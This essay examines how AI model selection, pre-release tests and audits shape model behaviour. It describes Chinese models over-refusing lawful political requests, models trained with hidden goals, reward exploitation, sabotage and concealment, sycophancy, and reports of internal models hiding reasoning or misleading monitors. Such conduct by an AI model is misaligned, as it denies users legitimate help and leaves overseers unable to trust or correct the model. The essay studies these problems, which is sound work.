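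OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement in January, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That share of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in 2025 would be about 800,000 people. Some of them were building their own substitutes before the model was removed from ChatGPT on 13 February, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Software developers kept their access, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so they could still use the model's answers to train other models.

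Although OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it states that feedback from the model's fans "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the model's warmth. The market therefore changed what OpenAI trained its next models to do. Someone who tracked only which models OpenAI kept in service would miss this and conclude that the less validating lineage had simply won.

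A model can be warm without flattering users or agreeing to everything, but warmth and flattery may well correlate, since both please users. OpenAI's announcement includes no sycophancy scores, so it doesn't show whether the friendlier successors also flattered users more than GPT-5 did.

### China's tests before release

OpenAI chose among its own models. In China, the state also has a say. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain that since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before they offer the public an AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how to test the models:

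| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 types of risk | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The risks range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and leaking trade secrets. Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing every political question. The standard combines this selection with directed variation, because companies must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

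Random error is small in a test of this size. With 1,000 questions, a model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time has about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% pass mark, while one that does so 92% of the time has a 99% chance. Practice on the test questions is a bigger threat to accuracy. The standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. If they use the same questions for both, the pass rate may rise much more than the model's behaviour improves.

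It is also unclear how much selection takes place. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025, but the intensity of selection depends on how many failed. A company whose model fails can also retrain it and try again, in which case the test mainly affects training. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

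#### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, 10%, and was the only one released before the 2023 rules. The other three refused at least 32% of the time.

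That difference could be a response to regulation, but it is based on a single early model. ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness, and Pan and Xu stress that their study does not establish cause. They tested all nine models before the current standard took effect, so their results don't measure the effect of its pass marks.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a better method. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The four main Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China but 24.0% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. For the four American models, the figures were 22.9% and zero. General caution can't explain such a gap, because the same models received both versions of the requests.

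A broader comparison was inconclusive. The difference between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests, but this gap was not statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. The clearest finding is therefore about China as a subject. Regulation or training text written under censorship could have caused it.

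The Chinese models' refusals also extended beyond criticism of the state. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests merely to express support. They refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be overcautious because a forbidden answer harms them more than an unnecessary refusal. The standard's 5% limit on refusals would not prevent this, because it covers only one question bank.

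A test that counts refusals can also miss evasive answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected in 23% of their answers, for instance by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

Later models may not inherit all of a deployed service's behaviour. Ensafi and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese chatbot services that block content outright, separately from any refusals the model learned in training. A developer who downloads a model's weights and builds on them gets the trained refusals but not the filter on the company's own website. A regulator who tests the complete service could therefore see a high pass rate that is a poor guide to how the next model in the lineage will behave.

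### How often auditors find a planted flaw

The Chinese tests cover risks that the regulator has listed in advance, but an auditor may have to find a flaw that nobody has named. To measure how well auditors do this, researchers train a flaw into a model and ask people or software to find it without telling them what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early contest of this type, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in its reward. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI auditor found the same goal only 13% of the time under realistic conditions.

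AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 versions of a Llama model that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that described it or with example conversations, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI auditor then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour.

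The auditor named the right behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with an ordinary chat interface, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. The models that were hardest to audit had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Across all tools, the auditor found only 22.2% of the behaviours in these models.

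A detection rate is not yet an accuracy, because it ignores false alarms. Let d be the share of flawed models that the auditor flags and f the share of sound ones. If half of all candidates are flawed, the correlation between verdict and truth is:

ρ = (d − f) / (2√(m(1 − m))), where m = (d + f)/2

AuditBench contains no sound models, so it can't supply f. The table shows the accuracy for two possible values:

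| Audit | Flaws found (d) | ρ if f = 0 | ρ if f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams, hidden goal | 75% | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| AuditBench, chat only | 35.5% | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| AuditBench, hardest models | 22.2% | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The release gate described earlier needed an accuracy of about 0.27 to offset buyers' choices. All four audits exceed that if they never flag a sound model, but only two do if they flag one in five sound models. The gate also rejected 80% of candidates. If half the candidates are flawed, an auditor who finds 35.5% of the flawed ones, flags no sound models and rejects only what it flags would reject about 18% of candidates. The share of flawed models would then fall from 50% to 39%.

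These figures are rough for other reasons too. The auditors knew there was something to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than those that arise on their own. On the other hand, a company's own auditors have more time and may know which flaws to expect.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and did not flag either of two harmless ones. That is encouraging, but an auditor who catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment.

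Some behaviours are much harder to detect than others. Using only chat, the AuditBench auditor reliably noticed flattery, but it identified deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 attempts. It also often saw evidence without recognising what it meant. For example, summaries of test conversations clearly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy. OpenAI's testers may have had a similar problem with HH, if they sensed that something was wrong but could not say what.

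Audits can also change which flaws remain. Suppose half of the flawed candidates are of AuditBench's easiest type, for which the auditor finds 51.3% of behaviours, and half are of the hardest. After three independent audits that reject every model they catch, about 80% of the flawed models left would be of the hardest type. Even if no developer tried to cheat, the auditor would find only 28% of the surviving flawed models in the next round, compared with 37% at the start.

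### Whether later models behave better

If audits and release decisions work, each model generation should misbehave less than the one before. Developers look for this trend in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.

Suppose a card reports that the old model misbehaved in 10% of test conversations and the new one in 4%. The developer could divide this fall into three parts:

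- Retesting the old model on the new test gives 7%, so 3 points of the fall come from changing the test.
- The new model's candidates average 5%, so training accounts for 2 points.
- The candidate that the developer released scores 4%, so selection accounts for 1 point.

If a developer retests its older models for a new model's card, as Anthropic appears to do, readers can rule out a change of test as the reason the scores differ. To tell how much of the difference came from selection and how much from training, they would also need the scores of the candidates the developer rejected. Even then, the chosen model's low score would be partly luck unless the developer tested it again on new questions.

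The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is a useful case because outsiders tested both models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organisation Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found it much improved in simulated mental health crises. Changes to OpenAI's own tests therefore can't explain the improvement. But OpenAI had worked on both the model's training and its tests for sycophancy, and no one has published the scores of the GPT-5 candidates it rejected.

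A falling rate can also mean that models have become better at hiding a fault. In AuditBench, training against confession made the models admit their planted behaviours far less often, but they still showed the behaviours more than the original Llama model did. A system card based on models' own reports would have recorded a large improvement. It is therefore safer to measure what models do, preferably in situations they can't distinguish from real use.

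### Models that stay inside the company

The public mostly hears about selection when it fails. If OpenAI had listened to its testers and dropped HH, there would have been no scandal and probably no account of the decision. Case reports therefore can't show how often companies follow their testers' advice or quietly reject a profitable model because of its values.

Without data on the rejected candidates, the public also can't separate the effects of selection from those of training. Suppose HH scored 70 out of 100 for flattery. If the other finalists scored 50, choosing HH greatly increased flattery. If they also scored 70, the choice made no difference and training was entirely responsible. The public record would be the same in both cases. A company could settle the question by publishing the average and spread of its finalists' scores, without describing any of the models.

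By late 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources said that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use.

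The companies' executives make the selection decisions, and some employees fear that they will put profit first. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous and the test results unpublished, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the models are. They also can't yet tell whether the companies will turn down a very profitable model.

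Internal use would protect a model from some market selection, since customers could not reward it for flattering them, but the model could still influence later models. Treutlein and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses existing Claude models to help develop future ones. A withheld model that writes training data and code could have more influence on the next generation than a model that millions of people use. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

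Keeping a model internal also means fewer people can notice its faults. ChatGPT's users recognised HH's flattery within days, after OpenAI's formal tests had missed it. If only employees and a few chosen customers use a model, the company depends much more on its own auditors. The auditors' job may also be harder, because Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give false explanations to the people monitoring them.
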